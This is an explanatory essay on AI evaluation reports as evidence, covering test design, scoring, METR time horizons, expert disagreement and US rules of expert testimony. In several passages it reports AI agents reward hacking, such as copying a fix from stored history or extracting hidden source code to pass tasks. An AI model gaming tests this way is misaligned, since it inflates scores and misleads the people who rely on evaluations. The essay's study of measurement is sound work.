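# Evaluation reports on AI systems as evidence: fact, expert opinion and tests of credibility

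## What an evaluation report contains

An evaluation report on an AI system gives the results of tests of the system and the conclusions the report's writers draw from them. The writers may have run the tests themselves or examined somebody else's. An evaluation is the test itself, which measures what the system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026) outlines the process, in which the system receives tasks, a person or a program checks what it did, and the check produces a score.

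AI companies publish evaluation reports alongside new models, and nonprofits, government institutes and universities publish others. People who will never run a test use these reports to decide whether to release, buy, regulate or trust a system. The reports have no common form yet. In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing institute inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments on a draft guide. In that notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

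### A test of 120 tasks

In an invented example, a small evaluation group wants to know whether a new model can repair faults in business software without human help. The model will work as an agent, reading files, running commands and changing code over many steps, rather than returning a single answer as a chatbot would.

The choice of tasks comes first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government institutes in ten jurisdictions, advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, and then to define the exact ability they want to measure. The group chooses to measure the ability to find and correct a fault that a user has reported in a program of moderate size, and writes 120 tasks. Each consists of a faulty program, the user's complaint and a description of how the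 program should behave. The group keeps the tasks off the internet because a model that saw the answers in training, or found them online during the test, could score well without having the ability. Evaluators call this problem contamination. All 120 programs deal with accounts and stock control, so the results will be little evidence of how well a model can correct faults in hospital software.

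The choice of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that many evaluators reuse, can bias a result before any model is run. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, showed it competing with leading American models across a range of benchmarks. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before evaluating the model, and found weaker performance on some tests that DeepSeek's report had left out.

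Next the group specifies the system under test, which takes more than the model's name. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's staff ran a copy that stores the model's weights at reduced precision, because the Chinese developer Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. For the American models in the comparison, they switched off the outer safeguards during the capability tests, since refusals would have lowered the scores, and switched them back on for the safeguard tests. In the invented case, the group records the model's dated version, its reasoning setting, and that no outer safeguards were running.

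The model also needs a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control program through which it works on a task. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. When Epoch AI, a research group, ran the same models on one software benchmark with different harnesses, results shifted by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Evaluators who want to know the most a system can do therefore work to draw out its strongest performance, which they call elicitation. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The invented group tries three harnesses on a few practice tasks and keeps the best.

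The report also states the budget. The group allows each attempt three hours and five million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

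The group runs each task five times, for a total of 600 runs, because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome is the state of affairs at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

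The report next explains how the tasks were scored. A program scores 90 of them by running hidden checks on the repaired software. In another 20, the agent must also explain the fault to the user, and a second AI model grades the explanation against written criteria. Two engineers grade the last ten by hand. Anthropic's engineers describe the trade-offs among these methods. A program is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can fail a good answer that takes an unexpected form. In one airline-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better, and failed the task as written. A model can grade open-ended answers, but its verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

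The group then discards the 30 runs from six tasks that nobody could have solved, because a file the agent needed was missing. Reading the transcripts of the 361 passes, the group also finds 19 in which the agent came across the corrected program in the project's stored history and copied it. Evaluators call this reward hacking, which means gaining credit by a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend. The group decides to count the 19 as failures. The table gives the score under this choice and under other reasonable ones.

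| What the group counts | Passes | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, at first scoring | 361 | 600 runs | 60.2% |
| Runs on the 114 sound tasks, shortcuts as passes | 361 | 570 runs | 63.3% |
| The same runs, shortcuts as failures | 342 | 570 runs | 60.0% |
| The same runs, shortcuts left out | 342 | 551 runs | 62.1% |
| Sound tasks with at least one pass in five | 95 | 114 tasks | 83.3% |
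| Sound tasks with five passes in five | 38 | 114 tasks | 33.3% |

In this example the treatment of faulty runs changes the score by only three points, but the effect can be much larger. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers discounted the successes that came from reward hacking. Runs can also be lost to technical problems. In its evaluations of two earlier models, OpenAI could run only 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems, which it attributed to infrastructure trouble.

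The last two rows of the table come from the same runs as the third, but they show whether the agent ever succeeds and whether it always does. A buyer who wants dependable repairs needs the 33 per cent figure.

The group gives a summary score of 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 to allow for chance in which tasks were drawn from the many similar ones possible. Fewer tasks would give a wider interval. When the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI explained that the interval for the model's cyber estimate was wider than for other models because the estimate was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

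Finally, the group has to state its result in the report. It could write, "In 342 of 570 valid runs, the agent's repair passed every check," or "The model can repair most routine faults in business software without supervision," which is the version readers will remember.

### Who writes the reports

Developers write the evaluation reports that most people see first. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its own tests and those it invited others to run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary covering topics from weapons-related knowledge to child safety. Some statements in the summary stay close to the test results, such as that the model's rate of harmless responses is slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5. Others go well beyond the results, such as the assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment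 (a model acting against its makers' intentions) is low. For that assessment, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 risk report. A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level, supported only partly by test scores.

Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a system or review the developer's claims. They include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models; and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. Some evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside the company, and the terms of their access vary. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would have access similar to an employee's. Competitors can also be outside evaluators. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from running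 their internal safety tests on the other's public models.

Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute publish reports under their own names, sometimes on models whose developers did not request an evaluation. Academics build many of the benchmarks and publish model scores on them. Commercial leaderboards rank models continuously. Artificial Analysis, for example, combines several tests into one index and uses a language model to check whether some answers match the correct ones, as described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

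Outside evaluators do two different jobs: testing the model, and examining the developer's reasoning about tests the developer ran. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes several kinds of assessment in its report on third-party assessments. In replication, the outsider reruns the developer's tests to see whether the results match. In open-ended assessment, the outsider uses its own methods. In a methodology review, specialists run no tests but ask whether, for example, a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology. In a holistic review, the outsider checks the whole argument, from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

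Each method misses something. A methodology review cannot catch a bug that shows up only when the test runs, as the Forum concedes, and reviewers of documents learn how safeguards should work without seeing them under attack. A replication can confirm a number that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's playbook uses "evaluation" only for a specific test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on interviews and documents. The distinction is useful, but few writers keep to it, and "independently evaluated" may refer to either.

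### Who relies on them

An evaluation report's first readers are inside the company, where executives and boards use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Before that decision, evaluations are part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

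Regulators also use evaluation reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. Buyers compare products, and NIST (2026), in a request for comments on another draft document, listed business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Investors want to know whether a company's technical lead is real, and CAISI reported Z.ai's revenue and market value in the same document as its test scores. A court may have to decide whether a company's claim about performance was true. Politicians also use reports, and more freely. After CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement from NIST that it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation had found that the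 models lagged in performance, cost and security, but benchmarks cannot settle whether a country should depend on foreign suppliers.

Most readers of an evaluation report never see the transcripts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) starts from the observation that the public, regulators and companies usually rely on test results that developers publish. The study covers 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release.

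### What the published record looks like

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) give a partial measure of how much a reader could check. They built a public database that gathers scores from leaderboards, papers and developers' announcements into one format. In June 2026 it held 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The main finding is that 96.5 per cent of the scores are recorded without at least one basic setting that another person would need to run the test again, such as the limit on the length of the model's output. For agent tests like the invented one, the records never included the agent's plan or its limits. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic fields and the developers none. These figures describe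 the database, which draws on community contributions and automatic collection, so some developers may have disclosed settings that the collection missed, but it would take a great many such misses to change the overall picture.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2 per cent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had been reported by only one party, usually an outsider. The share that only the developer had reported was 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks, 12.5 per cent for general ones and 0.8 per cent for safety benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* puts the developers' share at 8 per cent in a larger snapshot of 134,652 scores on the project's website.

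Readers can depend on developers even though leaderboards produce most of the numbers by running thousands of models through standard tests. The figures released with a famous model come from the company that made it. Even for GPT-5, which had 213 results from 19 organisations, the database held only OpenAI's own scores on some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of those gaps may be due to chance, but others are hard to explain that way. For GPT-5 on one set of 500 mathematics problems, three organisations gave scores from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, had the same difficulty comparing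 that September's new models from the companies' own documents, because laboratories that report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

The coalition behind the database advises officials in *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* to treat a company's reported score as "a claim, not an audited fact". An audit, though, would settle only part of what readers want to know. Under each heading, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 separately lists the results, CAISI's overall assessment, and what the developer reported about itself. The results are success rates with margins of error. The assessment is that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. That "probably" is a judgment CAISI's staff made by weighing the scores, and it doesn't appear in any log file.

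The invented group also weighed its evidence. Anyone with its logs can count 342 passes, but people decided that the 19 shortcuts were failures, that six tasks were unfair, and that 60 per cent on accounting and stock-control programs amounts to "most routine faults in business software". Is a reader who accepts the group's report accepting a record or a judgement?

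## Which statements are fact and which are opinion

A reader who accepts the invented group's report accepts both facts and opinions, and can tell them apart by asking what would show each statement to be wrong. A log file can refute some statements. Others can be refuted only by new tests or better arguments from specialists, and for a few it is hard to name anything that would settle the matter. Statements in evaluation reports fall into five levels, from the transcript of a single run up to the judgement that a risk is low.

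### What could show a statement wrong

"In run 214 the agent opened the stock file and rewrote one function" is a statement about a transcript. It is false if the log shows something else, or if the attached log is from another run or an older version of the model. Anyone who can read the log can check the statement.

The number of passes depends on the group's scoring rule as well as the logs. Another person who applies that rule to the same logs should also get 342, and an arithmetic error or a bug in the scoring program would make the count false. A recount cannot show whether the rule was a good one. A reader who would have counted the 19 shortcuts as passes disagrees with the rule rather than the arithmetic.

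An estimate, such as the group's 60 per cent, covers more than the runs that took place. Testing a new batch of similar tasks could show it to be wrong, and so could finding an error in the statistics.

The claim that a model cannot do something is easier to refute than the claim that it can. A few genuine successes are enough, so the claim is only as reliable as the elicitation effort behind it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves what the model needs to remember as a run grows longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction might have sincerely reported that the model could not finish exercises it was able to finish. The claim that a model has an ability fails if the model does badly on fresh tasks of the kind named, or if contamination explains its successes.

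Judgements of risk are the hardest statements to refute. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to the dangers that AI would automate AI research and that a model would copy itself and run outside human control. New data could change the estimate, but it is much less clear what could overturn the judgement. If harm followed, METR could correctly reply that unlikely things sometimes happen, and if no harm followed, the risk might still have been high. A critic would have to dispute METR's reasons, such as its view that nothing critical to risk had changed in the model's design or training incentives.

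A statement of fact is one that a reader can check against a record without expert judgement, such as a statement about a transcript or a count. An expert opinion is a conclusion that depends on specialist judgement about what the records show, such as a claim about ability or risk. Estimates are harder to classify, and most of the dispute over whether results are fact or opinion is about them.

### The argument for treating results as opinion

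Someone could argue that the whole report is opinion, including the numbers, because results depend on choices that need expert judgement, and competent experts choose differently. On this view, readers should be free to challenge a result as they would any specialist's opinion, much as a court lets the other side question an expert witness.

The premise that results depend on choices is well supported. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because each one involves both technical decisions and decisions about values, which are hard to separate. The review covers publications mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so it is better evidence that all benchmarks involve such decisions than of how far the decisions distort a typical score.

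METR's time horizon depends on several conventions. It is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, so METR needs a length for every task, and it gets most of them by timing paid professionals. One of the method's main authors lists the conventions in a January post for METR (2026). METR combines several people's times with the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would have made the times about 25 per cent longer. It leaves out attempts that failed, because the reasons are often irrelevant, although a failure after five hours is some evidence that a task takes more than five. It hires skilled professionals, but engineers at the leading AI laboratories would be faster. The author thinks different conventions could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

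Some choices of this sort clearly take an expert, though not all do. When METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A researcher makes each estimate, sometimes after consulting a specialist. METR later compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and its analysis suggested that 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A single timed attempt by a human was not much better, at a factor of about three.

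The evidence also supports the premise that competent experts choose differently. In a March note on its own assumptions, METR (2026) fitted eleven alternatives to its usual curve to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. The alternatives it considered reasonable gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out tasks that anyone can find online, which METR also considered reasonable, cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the outside statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore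 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. Readers can already challenge a count by recounting, and that does not make the count an opinion. The argument must therefore be about challenges to the reasoning, so it applies only to results reached by reasoning. Disagreement also does not make all choices equally good. Until March 2026 METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that flattened the curves. METR called this a mistake and removed it, which lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Alternative curves that METR considers reasonable lower them by up to 35 per cent. The error had a smaller effect than the legitimate difference of judgement, so a reader cannot tell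 the two apart by the size of their effects.

Data can also settle some of these choices. METR compared its candidate curves by removing one family of related tasks, fitting each curve to the others and predicting the results on the missing family. A version with one common slope for all models predicted best. An analyst who prefers another curve would need to explain why, which would be unnecessary if the choice were a matter of taste.

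### Thermometers

One objection is that all measurement involves choices. "It was 21 degrees at noon" is a fact, even though somebody chose the temperature scale and decided to hang the thermometer in the shade and how long to wait before reading it. If such choices turned a measurement into an opinion, few measurements would be facts.

A thermometer reading also depends on human choices, but these are usually considered uncontroversial because they follow settled conventions. People agreed on those conventions long before today's reading, for reasons unrelated to today's weather, and someone else with another thermometer will get nearly the same number. AI evaluation has few conventions as settled as these. Journalists and researchers have compared METR's chart to Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and to the Keeling Curve, which tracks carbon dioxide in the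 air. Nguyen and Fithian point out that those charts plot physical quantities, whereas METR's points are statistical estimates that other people can criticise and improve.

The reply is sound, but a convention guarantees only that two readings are comparable, not that either is accurate. METR's convention is to count a run as a failure if the model cheats. In June it applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. The resulting estimate was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

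METR (2026) could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and cited its rules, but it published all three figures and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported, so few tasks are long enough to test the higher estimates. METR could have followed its convention without any special judgement, but it needed judgement to recognise that the convention had stopped working.

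The objection therefore shows that choices alone do not make a result an opinion. A choice matters when no convention has settled it, or when the case falls outside the range the convention was made for.

### What the word "opinion" would excuse

Labelling such statements opinion would also let people off too easily, because an author who published a false number could say afterwards that it was only a view. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recalls that companies selling AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). One advertisement promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found no empirical evidence accompanying such claims, and when they tested the tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries. A promise of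 100 per cent is a claim about how often something happens, so calling it the company's opinion of its own design would not make it any less false.

Critics who dislike METR's chart could also misuse the label by calling the whole chart opinion because it depends on judgement. That would dismiss a strong finding along with the weak ones. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated the horizons of 26 models, do not dispute the main finding, that horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting does not use the models' release dates, so the method could not have built in the trend. The METR author who listed the method's weak points writes that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, but he stands by the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. Horizons on the chart differ by factors of thousands, so an error of a factor of two in one of them barely changes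 the slope of the trend line.

Both complaints are fair, and they are good reasons not to label an entire report "opinion". But they don't show that every number in a report is a fact. METR's later, much lower figure for GPT-5.4 was not an admission that its first figure was false, as it would have been if the first had been a statement of fact.

### Sorting the GPT-5.4 estimate

A third position is to classify each claim in the report separately instead of labelling the report as a whole. This is harder than it seems, because one short sentence, such as "GPT-5.4 has a time horizon of 13 hours", can contain several claims.

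METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a time horizon. An agent attempts every task six times. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag the runs that look like reward hacking, and several people check the flagged runs and decide which to score again. For GPT-5.4, the original scores gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, and the revised scores gave about 6.

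The mathematics explains how a review of individual runs could halve the result. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human professional, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For recent models the curve is rather flat. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. If GPT-5.4's slope was similar, a horizon of 13 hours means a 57 per cent chance on an eight-hour task, and a horizon of 6 hours means a 46 per cent chance. Eleven points of success rate are enough to double the headline figure.

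| Statement about GPT-5.4 | Fact or judgement | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued certain commands in a given run | Fact | The stored log |
| The scoring program passed that run | Fact | Running the program again on the same output |
| The run passed by a shortcut that the task ruled out | Judgement, though often an easy one | The task's wording, or other reviewers |
| Runs like it should count as failures | Judgement | A better reason for treating them otherwise |
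| With those runs as failures, the curve crosses 50 per cent at about 6 hours | Fact | Fitting the same curve to the same scores |
| GPT-5.4 has an even chance on software tasks that take a professional 6 hours | Judgement | Fresh tasks of that length |

Whether a run was reward hacking is sometimes almost a matter of fact. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and a reader doesn't need to be a specialist to see what is wrong with that. Other cases depend on what the instructions forbade, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

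How to count a run in which the agent took a shortcut is a separate question that no transcript can answer, because the agent might or might not have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Reviewers who count all such runs as failures assume that it never would have, and those who count them all as successes assume that it always would have. On that question alone, the two figures for GPT-5.4 are therefore lower and upper bounds, and its honest ability probably lay somewhere between them. A buyer who needs dependable work would do well to use the lower figure, while someone worried about dangerous abilities has reason to keep the higher one in mind.

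Sorting statements into fact and opinion is less reliable when an evaluator hides a judgement inside a definition. "The model passed 80 per cent of tasks, as defined in the appendix" may be true and still mislead. It helps if the author states the choice in the sentence itself, as in "about 6 hours, with reward-hacked runs counted as failures". Readers can then check the figure and see which condition they might dispute.

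Separating fact from opinion can also show that a conclusion does not depend on the figure reported beside it. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR trusted none of its three time-horizon estimates, so it based these judgements on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Refuting the 11.3-hour estimate would therefore not undermine either judgement.

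### When each step is sound and the chain fails

Sorting claims one at a time misses some errors, because each claim can be reasonable while the conclusion someone builds from them is not. Reynolds's paper is about this problem. The conclusions people care about usually take several steps. For example, someone might reason that a model scores well on a test, so it has an ability, so a product built on it will do a professional task, so the work will be good once a human has reviewed it. Reynolds borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "projectibility" for the question of whether a particular step from observed cases to unobserved ones is warranted.

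Goodman's own example was about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green", and also the description "green if examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue". The two descriptions disagree about emeralds first examined after that date, but the evidence so far cannot show which is right. The same problem arises with test scores. A model that answers legal questions correctly from supplied documents may have a general ability in legal reasoning, or may only be good at answering questions from supplied documents, and more questions of the same type will not show which.

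Reynolds's main example is an invented law firm considering an AI assistant that searches a legal database and drafts memos. The firm has two sound findings: the underlying model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who follow a written review procedure catch 99 per cent of the fabricated citations in the assistant's drafts. Both findings could be true and one memo in five still be defective, if the assistant's search missed a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20 per cent of requests. The benchmark did not test searching, and reviewers looking for fabricated citations would see nothing in the draft to show that a case was missing. A reader who multiplied the two error rates would wrongly expect about one bad memo in a thousand.

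Reynolds's remedy for this kind of failure is to record the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period covered for each study, and then compare the entries. Here the two studies differ in both system and outcome, which a careful clerk could spot. The commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had a similar gap. The advertising was about false citations, but the Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of queries.

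A chain can break even where all the entries match. Suppose that one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90 per cent of the defects, for the same systems and the same requests. To predict the final memos from the benchmark score, an analyst needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d

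where B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The review study gives only P(Z | D), an average over all the systems. Using it in the formula is safe if the benchmark score has no bearing on how well review works once the state of the draft is known. That may well be false. Some made-up numbers show how. Say the high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100, all of them with a missing authority, and lawyers catch five. The low-scoring system produces 40, all with invented citations, and lawyers catch every one. Lawyers have then caught 45 defects out of 50, which is 90 per cent. A firm that buys the high-scoring system and applies the average expects one defective memo in 100 and gets five. With the worse system it would have had none.

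It is often better to skip the chain and test the finished work. Reynolds describes a hypothetical study in which a firm runs 200 past requests of each of two types through the assistant and the review, having decided beforehand to accept defects in at most 3 per cent of memos. In his invented results, memos on termination clauses pass, with one defect in 200 and an upper bound of 2.35 per cent on the defect rate. When irrelevant cases are added to the search results, there are two defects and the upper bound is 3.11 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. Memos on reasonable notice fail, with 18 defects. The firm learns this without finding out whether the model has any general ability in legal reasoning. The counts are facts, given the rules for scoring a defect, but the 3 per cent limit is the firm's decision about how much error to accept, which no test could determine.

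### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most readers of evaluation reports cannot carry out an analysis like that, so when specialists disagree they have to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examines this problem in *Experts* (2001). He defines an expert as someone who has substantially more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, about a subject than most people do, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions in it. This is different from having a reputation for expertise. Novices have difficulty judging experts because they have no opinions on the subject that they trust enough to judge them by.

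Goldman compares a novice judging between experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. A reader who knows no statistics can ask similar questions about an evaluator, such as whether they saw the transcripts or tested the model with its safeguards switched off.

Goldman proposed five sources of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts proper: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what people qualified to appraise the experts think of them, what interests or biases the experts have, and how often they have been right before. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) lists these sources and then criticises them.

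Levy accepts that these are marks of a reliable expert and that people use them, but he denies that a novice can use them to settle a hard dispute, because applying them properly takes expertise the novice lacks. A practised debater will seem to win the exchange whether or not he is right. Agreement among experts counts for less if they merely follow one another, and only an insider can tell how much deference is healthy in a given field. Levy concludes that the tests mostly help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the tests work for people who already trust reliable sources.

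Goldman warned that additional experts add nothing if they would have agreed whatever was said. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, shares his doubts about counting experts but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. With time horizons, we can at least say where the agreement comes from. Nguyen and Fithian agree with METR that the trend is exponential, and since they wrote their own models, this supports METR's statistics. But they used METR's tasks and human times, so their agreement is no evidence that the tasks resemble real work. A layperson can find out that the two groups shared data, but how much that matters is harder to say, and Levy has a point there.

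Track records may be the most useful of the five tests, though they can mislead. METR has corrected its figures in public, and a novice who counted corrections would rate it below an evaluator who never released any code for others to check. Scoring predictions is a better approach. METR's researchers extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month in 2030, which anyone will be able to check. Nobody can score the judgement that a model's risk of catastrophe is low in the same way, because a single outcome is such weak evidence of whether the judgement was right. On that question the novice has to rely more on the experts' arguments, but Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who argues badly.

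## How courts separate fact from expert opinion

Jurors are novices in Goldman's sense, and judges have spent decades working out what specialists may tell jurors. The resulting rules were not written for evaluation reports, but they cover the same five levels of statement. Judges have found the distinction between fact and opinion useful in some places and have abandoned it in others.

### Who may give an opinion

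American federal courts follow the *Federal Rules of Evidence*. Under Rule 602, ordinary witnesses may testify only about what they know firsthand. Rule 701 also lets them give an opinion if it rests on what they perceived, helps the jury, and needs no scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. A passenger may testify that a car was going fast, but estimating its speed from skid marks requires an expert.

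Rule 702 governs experts, who qualify by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expertise will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule has stated this standard of proof only since 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, recalls that many courts had been leaving the conditions for the jury to weigh.

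The law is stricter with expert testimony than with lay testimony. Imwinkelried (2025), in *The Continuing Battle over the Epistemology of Lay and Expert Testimony*, observes that experts testify at the vast majority of trials, but that lawyers have a strong incentive to present their evidence as lay opinion. An evaluator who presents a judgement as a count benefits in much the same way, by avoiding stricter scrutiny.

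Rule 703 lets an expert base an opinion on material the jury never sees, even if that material would be inadmissible, as long as experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. Under Rule 705, experts may give an opinion and their reasons before setting out the data, but the other side can make them disclose the data on cross-examination. Readers of a published evaluation report have no cross-examination, so when the data stay private, they get the opinion and its reasons but have no way to demand the data.

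Suppose the invented group adds a judgement of risk to its report, and someone offers the report's contents as evidence in an American civil trial. The rules would apply roughly as follows.

| Statement | How it could reach the jury | Where the other side would attack |
|---|---|---|
| In run 214 the agent rewrote one function | The log itself, with proof that it is genuine | The log is from another run or model |
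| 342 of 570 valid runs passed | A summary of the logs | The arithmetic, and the rule for counting shortcuts |
| The success rate on similar tasks is 60 per cent, give or take 7 points | An expert | The statistical assumptions, and how the group chose the tasks |
| The model can repair most routine faults in business software | An expert | The distance between the tasks and the claim |
| The risk from using it unsupervised is low | An expert | The reasons, and whether they support the conclusion |

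Rule 1006 lets a party prove the content of bulky records with a summary or calculation, but only if the other side can inspect the originals. A court would accept "342 of 570" as a summary because an opponent could recount from the transcripts, which readers of evaluation reports can seldom do. If the group's engineer wanted to explain why the 19 shortcuts should count as failures, that explanation would probably need to satisfy Rule 702.

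### Testing the expert's method

The Supreme Court set out how judges should examine an expert's method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children were born with serious birth defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Merrell Dow's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families offered eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and new analyses of the published data. The lower courts excluded this evidence, mainly because the field had not generally accepted the experts' methods.

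The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not a precondition for admitting expert evidence, and sent the case back. As a flexible guide, it suggested that judges consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control how it is applied, and whether the field accepts it. The families still lost, because the appeals court excluded their evidence again under the new test.

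METR's estimate of about 6 hours for GPT-5.4 would do fairly well on this list. Anyone with fresh tasks of known length could test it, and Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis is the kind of criticism peer review is supposed to supply. METR also publishes error margins, but they do not account for the choice of counting rule. The estimate is weakest on standards, because METR has written conventions that no other evaluator has to follow. A judge would probably let a jury hear the estimate and leave the disputes about it to cross-examination.

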